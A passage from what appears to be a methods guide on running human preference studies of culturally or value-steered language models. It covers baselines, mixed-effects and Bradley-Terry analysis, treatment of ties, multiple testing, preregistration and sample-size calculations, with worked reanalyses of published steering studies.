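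A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single answer may not be typical. Both studies of steered text used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so gives a fixed answer. Greedy decoding makes a study easier to repeat, but users usually get randomly sampled answers. Chen and colleagues show that sampling matters a little. When PRISM participants rated two answers sampled from the same model, surface features predicted their preference 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

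Whether to sample several answers depends on how many prompts are available. Leaving aside differences between raters, the variance of the preference share is roughly

σ_p² / P + σ_g² / (P · G) + σ_e² / N

where P is the number of prompts, G the number of answer pairs generated per prompt and N the number of judgments. The three σ² terms are the variation between prompts, between generations for the same prompt, and in the judgments themselves. Adding prompts reduces the first two terms, while adding generations reduces only the second. A study with room for 108 pairs does better with 108 prompts and one pair each than with 36 prompts and three pairs each. If only 36 prompts are suitable, three pairs for each are better than one. In either case, researchers have to use the answers they get. Picking the best of several generations for the steered model would compare its best work with the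 baseline's average.

If raters need a translation, the same translator should handle both answers in a pair without knowing which is steered. Some languages require choices about politeness that English doesn't. Hindi has three words for "you", and Japanese verbs change with politeness. If one answer stresses family duty and the translator uses a more deferential form in it, the apparent difference in values grows. The researcher can prevent this by fixing the level of politeness in advance and having a second bilingual reader check the pairs against the English.

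### Which baseline answers which question

The right baseline depends on what the study has to establish, because a method can beat the untuned model and still be no better than a plain prompt.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Untuned model, target not named | Did steering change the answers in a way that raters recognise? |
| Same model with a prompt naming the target | Does the method do better than simply asking? |
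| Another steering method | Which of the two methods should a developer use? |
| Prompt alone, against prompt plus steering | Does steering add anything once the prompt names the target? |

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, cover most of this table with one design. They generated creative writing with and without the sentence "I am from [country]" in the prompt, and with and without activation steering, which gives four conditions. On one model, Gemma-2-9B, steering without the sentence beat the sentence alone on cultural faithfulness in 48 percent of comparisons and lost in 24 percent. Steering also helped when the prompt already named the country. Two LLMs judged these comparisons, and their disagreements counted as ties. The result is a reason to run the same four conditions with human judges, but it doesn't replace that test. It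 also concerns cultural content in stories more than values, and a story can win by mentioning local food.

Without a prompting baseline, a human study can leave readers unaware that a steering method's strongest competitor is missing, as happened in Xenos and colleagues' study. Their method won 58 to 67 percent of comparisons on the combined human score against each of the three other steering methods and the unsteered model. But the human study left out a short instruction to focus on the concept, which scored higher than their method on the same benchmark with an LLM judge, for example 0.97 against 0.78 out of 2 on Llama 3.1 8B. Their method scored above prompting on personality traits and emotions, so the ranking can depend on what the developer is steering.

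Comparing two steering methods is useful once both have beaten a plain prompt. Tran and colleagues' raters compared only two specialised methods, so we can't tell from their votes whether either was better than prompting. Both methods also need the same base model and equal tuning effort, or the result may reflect differences in the model or tuning rather than the methods themselves.

Any baseline should have the same word limit, decoding settings and instruction about naming the country as the steered model. If researchers can afford only one comparison, the plain prompt is usually the best choice, since developers who don't use steering rarely do nothing instead. To test whether the change is specific to the target, researchers could use a baseline steered toward another country or have two value groups judge the same outputs.

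### Checklist

Before collecting judgments:

- State which pool the prompts come from, how many it contains and how you selected from it.
- If you selected for difference, add a random sample of the other prompts and report both shares.
- Fix the steering strength and the wording of the baseline prompt on prompts that raters won't see.
- Include a baseline that names the target in a plain prompt.
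- Give both models the same word limit and decoding settings, and compare the lengths of their answers.
- Remove markup from both answers.
- Search for refusals, cut-off sentences and mentions of the country or value, and apply the same rule to both models.
- Decide how many answers to generate per prompt, and don't pick among them by quality.
- Ask about fit to the target first and about usefulness separately, with "tie" and "neither" as options.
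- Hide the source of each answer from raters, translators and anyone who screens the pairs.
- Randomise the position of the answers and the order of the prompts for each rater.
- Try the task on a few people from the value group, and ask what decided their choices.
- Publish every prompt and response pair, including those you excluded.

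## Analysing the judgments

Suppose 40 raters each judge ten response pairs and choose the steered response in 240 of the 400 judgments, a preference share of 60 percent. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.0245, and the 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the share, would run from 55.2 to 64.8 percent.

Judgments from the same rater tend to be alike. In an extreme case, 24 of the 40 raters always choose the steered response and the other 16 never do. The study then contains 40 independent pieces of information instead of 400, and the confidence interval runs from 45 to 75 percent. Judgments of the same prompt also tend to be alike. If the steered answer to one prompt is unusually good, most raters who see it will vote for it, but their votes provide little evidence about other prompts.

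Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often ordinary significance tests find false differences between systems. They had 60 people judge machine-written summaries, then used the results to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good. A test at the 5 percent level should find a false difference in 5 percent of such studies. When three annotators judged all 100 documents, ordinary tests found a false difference in about 40 percent of the studies.

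### The mixed-effects logistic model

A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both kinds of dependence. Let y_ij be 1 if rater i chooses the steered response to prompt j, and 0 otherwise. The model is

ln[P(y_ij = 1) / P(y_ij = 0)] = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_u²), vⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ_v²)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing the steered response, which is 0 when the probability is 50 percent and positive when the probability is higher. β₀ is the log-odds for a typical rater on a typical prompt. The rater term uᵢ is how much more or less rater i favours steered responses than a typical rater does, and σ_u is the spread of these differences across raters. The prompt term vⱼ is the corresponding difference for prompt j, and σ_v is the spread across prompts. Statisticians call the two terms crossed because each rater judges several prompts and several raters judge each prompt.

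Suppose the software reports β₀ = 0.50 with a standard error of 0.18. The probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.50)) = 1 / (1 + 0.607) = 0.62

In log-odds, the ends of the interval are 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or 0.147 and 0.853. Converting each end in the same way gives 54 and 70 percent. For a rater with uᵢ = 0.8 and a prompt with vⱼ = −0.6, the log-odds are 0.70 and the probability is 67 percent.

The 62 percent is slightly higher than the share of votes the model predicts across all raters and prompts. If σ_u is 1 and σ_v is 0.5, that share is about 60 percent, because differences between raters and prompts pull the average toward 50. Papers should state which of the two figures they report.

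*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses this statistical model to analyse people's choices between pairs of stories, one of them written by a reasoning model. It has 18 sets of 140 judgments, one set for each combination of models and question. The intervals were much wider than they would have been if the judgments had been treated as independent, and only five of the 18 excluded 50 percent.

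*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) uses a simpler method. It fits an ordinary logistic regression, then calculates standard errors that allow for clustered judgments, with a correction for its small number of readers. Steen and Markert suggest another simple method, averaging related judgments into independent units before testing. A steering study could do this by calculating one preference share per rater, but this accounts for the relation between judgments of the same prompt only if no two raters judge the same prompt.

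### What the prompt and country terms support

Researchers usually want their conclusions to apply to prompts beyond those they used. If 5,000 raters judge one response pair for each of the same ten prompts, the researchers will know almost exactly how people vote on those ten pairs, but they will still have only ten prompts. With β₀ = 0.50 and σ_v = 0.8, the prompts alone contribute a standard error of 0.8 / √10 = 0.25, so the interval runs from 50 to 73 percent however many raters take part. A model without the prompt term would give a tiny interval that applies only to those ten pairs.

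In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language experiments that tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the criticism to social psychology in 2012. Including a random effect for prompts in the analysis supports a claim about prompts like those in the study, but it can't correct for how researchers selected them.

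Agarwal and colleagues added a similar term for country to estimate the overall preference for their tuned models over the untuned one. This term treats India, Brazil and Japan as a random draw from a larger set of countries and estimates how much countries vary. Three countries are too few to estimate that variation. Even if researchers knew the three true values exactly, the spread across all countries could be from about half to six times the spread among these three.

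The estimates for the three countries were 0.72, 0.58 and 0.71, or 0.94, 0.32 and 0.90 in log-odds. The log-odds have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.35. With only three values, a rough 95 percent interval for the mean extends 4.30 standard errors either side, from −0.14 to 1.58, or from 47 to 83 percent. Because this interval includes 50 percent, the estimates do not establish that raters in other countries would prefer such models.

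The published overall result, 0.66 with a z-score of 4.26, implies a much narrower interval of 59 to 72 percent. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results without the country term, so their figure is best read as an average for these three countries. Their second model, which treats country as a fixed effect, suits the data better. It estimates a separate preference for each country, without any assumption about other countries.

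### VIVALDI: win rates without counts

Rakshit and colleagues built VIVALDI, a system that rewrites a model's advice to match a target value profile. To get the profile for each scenario, they ask the model itself, GPT-4o, which of Schwartz's ten values its advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. VIVALDI then detects the values in a draft, compares them with the profile and rewrites the draft where they differ. It can revise the final answer, the written reasoning that precedes it, or both, with a limit of one or two rewrites, which gives six settings.

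The human evaluation used 60 randomly drawn scenarios, with one comparison per scenario for each setting, 360 in total. Annotators saw the profile and two unlabelled responses in random order, and answered "Which demonstrates the stated values better?" They could choose a tie but were told to do so sparingly. When VIVALDI revised only the final answer, the baseline was the model's "fast" answer, written without reasoning. In the other settings, it was the model's "slow" answer, written after reasoning.

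The paper reports win rates of 56.7 to 72.4 percent, excluding ties, and concludes that raters preferred every version of VIVALDI to its baseline. According to its appendix, the authors reported a separate tie rate, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't give the number of wins or annotators. The authors divided the comparisons between two spreadsheets, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that only one person judged each comparison.

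If so, the win rates narrow down the missing counts. No setting can have more than 60 votes, and the only fractions within that limit that round to 68.0 percent are 17/25 and 34/50. The table uses the largest possible count for each setting, since annotators were supposed to avoid ties. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple one in small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

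Here p is the win rate, n is the number of votes and z is 1.96.

| What VIVALDI revised | Baseline | Win rate | Possible count | Implied ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, one rewrite | Slow | 56.7% | 34 of 60 | 0 | 44–68% |
| Reasoning, two rewrites | Slow | 60.0% | 36 of 60 | 0 | 47–71% |
| Answer, two rewrites | Fast | 65.2% | 30 of 46 | 14 | 51–77% |
| Answer, one rewrite | Fast | 68.0% | 34 of 50 | 10 | 54–79% |
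| Both, two rewrites | Slow | 71.4% | 40 of 56 | 4 | 59–82% |
| Both, one rewrite | Slow | 72.4% | 42 of 58 | 2 | 60–82% |

Revising only the reasoning may have had no effect, because both intervals include 50 percent. Rakshit and colleagues describe these results as "smaller but still positive gains", but their automated measure of alignment with the profile barely changed after one rewrite of the reasoning, from 0.432 to 0.431. The uncertainty could also be greater than the table shows. The 56.7 percent could be 17 of 30, with 30 ties, rather than a result with no ties, and it would be odd for annotators to declare no ties in one setting and 14 in another. With 30 ties, the interval would be 39 to 73 percent.

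The evidence is better for the settings that revised the final answer. But all these intervals ignore differences between annotators. If only two people made the judgments, a mixed-effects model could not help much, because two are too few to estimate how much annotators vary.

### Three ways to treat ties

Researchers can drop ties, count each as half a vote for each response, or include them in the statistical model as a separate outcome. Dropping ties is common, but the preference share then describes only the judgments that favoured one response. If 200 judgments consist of 90 votes for the steered response, 60 for the baseline and 50 ties, the steered response's share is 60% when ties are dropped and 57.5% when they are counted as half votes.

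An ordered logistic model does the last of these. Steen and Markert use a version with rater and document terms for scores on a seven-point scale, and the same approach works for the three ordered outcomes of baseline, tie and steered. It assumes that each rater has some underlying strength of preference β plus random variation, and declares a tie when the result falls within a distance c of zero:

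ln[P(steered) / (1 − P(steered))] = β − c

ln[P(baseline) / (1 − P(baseline))] = −β − c

In the example, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30, so the left sides are −0.20 and −0.85. Solving the two equations gives β = 0.32 and c = 0.52. Converting β to a probability gives 58 percent, the share the model would predict if raters had to choose.

| Treatment | Steered share | 95% interval | What the share describes |
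|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 60.0% | 52–68% | Votes from raters who had a preference |
| Split ties | 57.5% | 52–63% | All votes, with a tie worth half |
| Model ties | 58.0% | 52–64% | Predicted votes if raters had to choose |

For simplicity, these intervals treat the judgments as independent. The three results are close because only a quarter of the votes were ties. With 18 votes for the steered response, 12 for the baseline and 170 ties, dropping the ties would still give 60 percent, while splitting them would give 51.5 percent. Reporting only the 60 percent would hide the fact that most votes were ties.

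If the counts in the VIVALDI table are right, splitting the ties would lower the win rate for two rewrites of the answer from 65.2 to 61.7 percent. The best general policy is to model ties and publish all the counts, so readers can calculate the other figures. Votes for "neither" need their own count, because the rater has rejected both responses.

### Ranking several methods with Bradley-Terry scores

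A study might compare an unsteered model, a plain prompt, fine-tuning and activation steering. Reporting all six pairwise shares is possible but hard to read. A Bradley-Terry model instead gives each method a score θ, and the difference between two scores determines how often one method beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Only the differences between scores matter, so researchers fix one score at zero, usually the unsteered model's. If the plain prompt then scores 0.4 and fine-tuning scores 0.9, the predicted chance that fine-tuning wins is 71 percent against the unsteered model and 62 percent against the prompt. The software finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Since the method is a form of logistic regression, researchers can add rater and prompt terms as before.

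Giving each method a single score assumes that the methods can be placed on a single scale. This assumption fails if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can happen when different features decide different comparisons. Researchers should check the win rates that the scores predict for each pair of methods against the observed rates. They should also estimate separate scores for each value group, since a method that traditional raters rank first and other raters rank last could come out in the middle overall.

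The comparisons must also connect all the methods, which they don't in the VIVALDI study. Annotators compared answer revision only with the fast baseline and every other setting only with the slow one, so no chain of votes links the two sets. The 72.4 percent for revising both the reasoning and the answer is higher than the 68.0 percent for revising the answer alone, but its baseline may have been weaker. If annotators preferred fast answers to slow ones just over 55 percent of the time, a Bradley-Terry model would rate the two methods equally. The automated measure did score fast answers slightly higher than slow ones, at 0.451 to 0.432. Having annotators compare fast and slow answers on the same 60 scenarios would have connected the two sets.

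### What low agreement between raters means

Average scores can be stable even when individual judgments vary a lot, so low agreement between raters is not always a sign of bad data. Steen and Markert found this even for the quality of writing. When people scored the coherence of summaries, agreement on individual summaries was only 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then repeatedly split the judgments into halves with no raters or documents in common. The average scores of the five summary sources in one half correlated at 0.96 with those in the other.

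Raters can also disagree because their values differ. If 60 percent of raters always choose the response steered toward tradition, because they hold traditional values, and the other 40 percent always choose the baseline, two raters picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time. Two raters will agree just as often if all raters choose at random, with a 60 percent chance of picking the steered response. Agreement beyond chance is zero in both cases, although the raters in the first have firm and opposite views.

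Showing raters a few pairs twice, some time apart, reveals whether they have firm views or are choosing at random. Raters with firm views will repeat all their choices, while those choosing at random will repeat 52 percent of them. The mixed-effects model also distinguishes the two cases, because σ_u will be very large when raters have firm views and near zero when they choose at random.

A large σ_u shows that raters differ consistently, but the reason might be their taste in writing. Researchers who have given raters a values questionnaire can check by adding the relevant score xᵢ to the model:

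ln[P(y_ij = 1) / P(y_ij = 0)] = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

If β₀ is 0.4 and β₁, the coefficient on the centred tradition score, is 0.6, then Ben, who scored +0.9, has a 72 percent chance of choosing the response steered toward tradition. Ana, who scored −0.2, has a 57 percent chance. A β₁ clearly above zero is evidence that some of the disagreement comes from values.

How much agreement to expect depends on what raters are asked. Raters who match responses to a written profile all apply the same definitions, so low agreement suggests that the profile is unclear or the responses barely differ. Raters who report their own values should disagree if their values do, so high agreement across a diverse group suggests that they voted on something else, such as the quality of the writing.

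Agreement on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Rakshit and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 and 0.81 between two annotators who labelled the values in texts, but they don't report agreement for the preference judgments.

### Testing several countries or values

Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. If steering has no effect and researchers test five countries separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. For ten independent tests, such as one for each Schwartz value, it is 40 percent.

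The simplest remedy is to name one main test in advance. For each of two groups of readers, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* preregistered a comparison between human writers and the average of three language models, rather than a separate test for each model. A steering study could likewise test the average preference across its countries first and treat the results for individual countries as secondary.

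When every test matters, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent. Researchers order the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

For the possible VIVALDI counts, a simple test against 50 percent gives these results:

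| What VIVALDI revised | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, one rewrite | 0.0006 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Both, two rewrites | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Answer, one rewrite | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Answer, two rewrites | 0.039 | 0.0167 | No |
| Reasoning, two rewrites | 0.12 | 0.025 | No |
| Reasoning, one rewrite | 0.30 | 0.05 | No |

The result for one rewrite of the answer is borderline. An exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.015, which would miss the threshold.

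Holm's method is too strict for a first look at many values, where a few false positives do little harm. Researchers can instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results, and then confirm the interesting results in a new study.

A claim that steering works better in India than in Brazil needs a test of the difference between the two countries, which the model with country as a fixed effect provides. Finding a significant preference in one country but not the other isn't enough, because shares of 62 and 58 percent can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold and still be statistically indistinguishable.

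### What to preregister and report

Many of these choices can turn an unclear result into a significant one. Researchers who see the votes before choosing may, without meaning to cheat, drop the ties because the result then looks stronger. Preregistration prevents this by having them publish a dated analysis plan before they collect any judgments.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form that covers much of what a plan needs. It has questions about the systems, the sample of outputs, the evaluators, the design, each quality that evaluators judge, and ethics. The details that researchers enter include the exact wording of the question, the number of evaluators, the method for turning responses into scores, and the significance test. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of the form before the study.

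Belz and Thomson (2025) revised the Human Evaluation Datasheet in *HEDS 3.0*. They recommend completing it once the design is final, submitting it with the preregistration, and afterwards updating only what had to change, such as the number of evaluators. The new version has separate questions about agreement between evaluators and each evaluator's self-consistency, a distinction that matters when evaluators' values differ. It also includes a question about whether any of the study's authors were evaluators.

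Researchers complete one part of the form separately for each quality, so the country-typicality and own-values questions each need an entry. This part distinguishes goodness, where more is better, from features, where more may be better or worse depending on the context. How strongly a response expresses tradition is a feature.

The datasheet is for language evaluations in general, so a steering study has to add details of its own. For a comparison of steered models with a plain prompt in three countries, the additions might be:

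| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Value group | Nationals who live in the country and have lived there for at least ten years |
| Main comparison | Steered model against a prompt naming the country, averaged equally over the three countries |
| Main model | Ordered logistic, with rater and prompt terms and country as a fixed effect |
| Ties and "neither" | Model ties as the middle outcome; report "neither" votes separately |
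| Secondary tests | Each country separately, with Holm's correction |
| Exclusions | Raters who fail two of three attention checks; prompts that either model refuses |
| Repeated pairs | Two of each rater's twelve, to measure consistency |
| End of data collection | At a fixed number of raters per country, before anyone looks at the votes |

Papers have often left out basic information about how they collected and analysed judgments. Steen and Markert examined 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems published from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 58 didn't report the total number of annotators, and 47 included no statistical analysis. Without the number of annotators, readers can't tell whether 300 judgments came from three people or from 300.

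The most useful thing to publish is the data, with one row per judgment listing an anonymous rater code, the prompt, the two methods, their order on the screen and the choice. Other researchers can then fit the model themselves, treat ties differently or add a term the original analysis left out.

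## How many raters and prompts a study needs

Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant preference when a preference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65 percent of the population prefers the second. A study of 100 people will detect this preference more than 80 percent of the time, but a study of 25 people will do so only about 30 percent of the time.

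A significant result in favour of the second system from the study of 25 people would also overstate how many people prefer it. At least 18 of the 25 must choose that system for the result to be significant, which is 72 percent, when the true share is 65 percent. If researchers publish only their significant results, small studies will make steering look better than it is.

### Sample size for one preference share

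Suppose n independent judgments each favour the steered response with probability p. If raters have no preference, the standard error of the observed share is 0.5/√n, and a share above 50 percent is significant if it exceeds 50 percent by at least 1.96 of these standard errors. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true share has to be another 0.842 standard errors above it. Solving for n gives

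n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.60, this is (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or 194 judgments.

| True share | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

Halving the distance between the preference rate and 50 percent roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. If a quarter of votes are ties and the researchers drop them, detecting a 60 percent preference rate takes about 259 votes instead of 194, because only votes that favour one response count.

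The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect of a study whose size is fixed. Rakshit and colleagues had 60 comparisons for each setting of VIVALDI. Even if all 60 had been independent and none had been ties, the smallest share they could have detected with 80 percent power was 68 percent. Their results of 57 and 60 percent for revising only the reasoning are therefore poor evidence that it doesn't work.

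*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of judgments needed for 90 percent power, n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from an even split. Lee applied it to Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, 17.6 percent were within ten points of an even split, so the rule requires at least 263 votes for each of those pairs. Lee concludes that comparisons are often inconclusive because there are too few judgments, rather than because the models are equally good.

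Lee also recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In the paper's example, 56 percent of 50 pilot votes favour one model, which gives δ = 0.06 and a required sample of 731. But the pilot's 95 percent interval runs from 42 to 70 percent, and if the true share were 53 percent, the study would need about 2,900 judgments. Basing δ on the smallest preference that would matter in practice is safer. For example, a developer might decide that fine-tuning isn't worth its cost unless people choose the fine-tuned model's answers over a prompted model's at least 60 percent of the time.

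Small differences can be too expensive to detect. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons between machine translation systems at Microsoft, with about 600 human ratings per system. For English to French, the comparisons could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points or more on a 100-point scale, but the median difference was 1.2 points. At least twice as many ratings would have been needed for half of all the comparisons to reliably reach significance. Statistical techniques for reducing noise helped only as much as collecting about 20 percent more ratings.

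### Allowing for repeated raters and prompts

The numbers so far are for independent judgments. The intraclass correlation measures how similar judgments are when they share a rater or a prompt. For raters, it is the correlation between two votes by the same person on different prompts. It is 0 if knowing one vote doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if each person votes the same way on every prompt. For prompts, it is the correlation between two people's votes on the same prompt.

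Even a small correlation between votes by the same rater matters. When votes split evenly overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that two votes by the same rater match 55 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, a difference too small to notice by reading through the votes.

Suppose each rater judges m prompts and each prompt gets k judgments. Every judgment then shares its rater with m − 1 others and its prompt with k − 1 others. Adding up these correlations gives the design effect, the factor by which they inflate the variance of the preference share:

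D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ_r + (k − 1)ρ_p

Here ρ_r is the rater correlation and ρ_p is the prompt correlation. Dividing the number of judgments by D gives the effective number, which is how many independent judgments would be equally informative. The formula is approximate because prompts drawn at random don't all get the same number of judgments.

### What the Brazilian result could have shown

In the comparison between PLURAL's tuned model and the untuned one, 40 Brazilian raters each judged ten of 36 prompts. This gives 400 judgments, or 11.1 per prompt. Agarwal and colleagues don't report either correlation, so assume that both are 0.1:

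D = 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 10.1 × 0.1 = 2.91

The 400 judgments then provide about as much information as 137 independent ones, and the minimum detectable share is about 62 percent. The observed 58 percent was not significant, but the study could easily have missed a true preference of that size. The 95 percent interval for the observed share runs from about 50 to 66 percent, so the raters might have had no preference or might have preferred the tuned model as much as raters did in the three countries overall.

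The conclusion depends on the assumed correlations.

| Rater correlation | Prompt correlation | Effective judgments | Minimum detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 205 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 137 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 105 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 102 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 83 | 65% |

The published result of 58 percent would have been clearly significant with 400 independent judgments (z = 3.2). It wasn't significant, so the effective number of independent judgments must have been below about 150. If the two correlations were equal, each was therefore at least about 0.09. The overall preference of 0.66 had a z-score of 4.26, which similarly implies that the 1,040 judgments were equivalent to about 184 independent ones, although differences between the three countries account for some of that reduction.

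Card and colleagues advise against calculating the power of a finished study by treating the observed share as the true one. That calculation only restates the p-value, so a result exactly at the significance threshold always gives a power of about 50 percent. The minimum detectable share is more useful because it depends on the study's design and not on how the votes turned out.

Showing that steering makes no real difference takes far more data than this study had. If raters had no preference, researchers would need about 857 effective judgments for an 80 percent chance of showing that the share favoring the steered output was between 45 and 55 percent.

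### The ceiling set by the prompts

With N judgments from R raters on P prompts, the design effect formula can be rearranged as

1/n_eff = (1 − ρ_r − ρ_p)/N + ρ_r/R + ρ_p/P

where n_eff is the effective number of judgments. Recruiting more raters reduces the first two terms but not the third. However many raters take part, n_eff therefore can't exceed P/ρ_p. With 36 prompts and a prompt correlation of 0.1, the ceiling is 360.

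| Raters, ten judgments each | Judgments | Effective judgments | Minimum detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 137 | 61.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 218 | 59.4% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 310 | 57.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 338 | 57.6% |
| No limit | No limit | 360 | 57.4% |

The ceiling applies to conclusions about prompts in general, not to conclusions about those 36 response pairs alone.

The number of raters sets a similar ceiling of R/ρ_r, which is 400 for 40 raters. If the Brazilian raters had each judged all 36 prompts, they would have made 1,440 judgments, more than three times as many as they did, but the effective number would have risen only from 137 to 171.

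Researchers can solve the same equation for the number of raters they need. The table assumes correlations of 0.1 and ten judgments per rater.

| True share | Raters with 36 prompts | Raters with 100 prompts | Raters with 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Impossible | 650 | 191 |
| 60% | 76 | 44 | 38 |
| 65% | 21 | 17 | 17 |

The number of prompts makes little difference when a preference is strong, but it decides whether a study of a weak preference is feasible. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with machine-written news summaries. When two systems differed by only one or two points on an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, human judgments had a statistical power of about 20 percent with 100 articles and about 50 percent with 500.

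### Three raters and a hundred items

Card and colleagues reviewed 117 comparisons in which people had rated outputs on a scale, drawn from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. In 69 percent of the comparisons, the raters saw 100 items or fewer, and 57 percent had three ratings per item. The most common design was three workers rating 100 items.

To estimate the power of this design, Card and colleagues simulated studies using the variation between workers and between items in several large datasets. With the variation found in most of those datasets, the design was underpowered unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 required at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

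These results are for rating scales, but the design effect gives a rough idea of how the same design would do with preferences. Below, there are always 300 judgments, three for each of 100 prompts, and both correlations are 0.1.

| Raters | Judgments per rater | Effective judgments | Minimum detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 27 | 76% |
| 15 | 20 | 97 | 64% |
| 30 | 10 | 143 | 62% |
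| 75 | 4 | 200 | 60% |

With three raters, one person with unusual taste casts a third of the votes. The 76 percent figure is also optimistic, because three people are too few to estimate how much raters vary.

Steen and Markert ran the corresponding simulation for summaries rated on a seven-point scale. They fixed the number of documents at 100 and the number of judgments per summary at three, then varied the total number of annotators from 3 to 75. Power dropped sharply when there were only a few annotators. They treated the differences found in their own experiment as the true ones, so they caution that the absolute power is probably too high and use the results only to compare designs.

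### Many prompts or many raters per prompt

Steen and Markert also compared two ways of distributing the same number of judgments. In a crossed design, several annotators judge the same documents, while in a nested design, each annotator judges documents that nobody else does. The nested design always had more power, especially when there were few judgments in total. Nesting also does better under the formula for preferences. If 40 raters judge ten prompts each, their 400 judgments are equivalent to 211 independent ones when no two raters share a prompt, compared with 137 when they share 36 prompts.

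Recent work on machine learning benchmarks seems to recommend the opposite. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to allocate a fixed number of human ratings on tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and another whose answers were noisier, then looked for the design that could reliably tell the two apart with the fewest total ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the design with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten per item.

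The two recommendations differ because the studies estimate different things. In *Forest vs Tree*, the measures that gained most from extra raters compare the spread of a model's answers to an item with the spread of people's answers, and one rating per item can't show that spread. A preference share is an average over all the judgments, so it doesn't require an accurate estimate for each prompt. To estimate a preference share, researchers should usually follow Steen and Markert and add prompts.

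Researchers need more raters per prompt to find out which prompts the steered model loses on or which divide opinion. With the roughly 11 Brazilian judgments per prompt, each prompt's share has a margin of error of about 29 points either way. Reducing this to ten points would take 96 raters per prompt.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of the totals in *Forest vs Tree* are too low. The original simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, even though the same people rate many items. The follow-up resampled real ratings instead. In one dataset, the same raters had judged social media comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the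 eight measures, and doubled to 1,000 on three others. The paper recommends more raters per item, but the best number depended on the measure, and for accuracy in the batched data it was one.

### Comparing two countries

A study large enough to show that Indian raters prefer the steered model may be far too small to show that they prefer it more than Brazilian raters do. The first question compares one uncertain share with 50 percent, which is known exactly. The second compares two uncertain shares, so the variances add up. For shares p₁ and p₂ with a mean of p̄, the number of independent judgments needed in each country is

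n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 65 percent share in one country from a 55 percent share in another takes 376 judgments per country, or 752 in total. Detecting a ten-point gap between one country's share and 50 percent takes 194 judgments. Detecting a five-point difference between two countries takes about 3,000 in total.

The number of prompts also limits the effective sample size. With 36 prompts and a prompt correlation of 0.1, a study cannot reach 376 effective judgments, however many raters it recruits. With 100 prompts in each country and ten judgments per rater, detecting the ten-point difference requires 109 raters per country, or 218 in total. Detecting 60 percent in one country would require only 44.

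The difference between two groups is also often smaller than either group's preference. If the steered model wins 66 percent of votes in one country and 61 percent in another, both countries clearly prefer it, but the difference between them is only five points.

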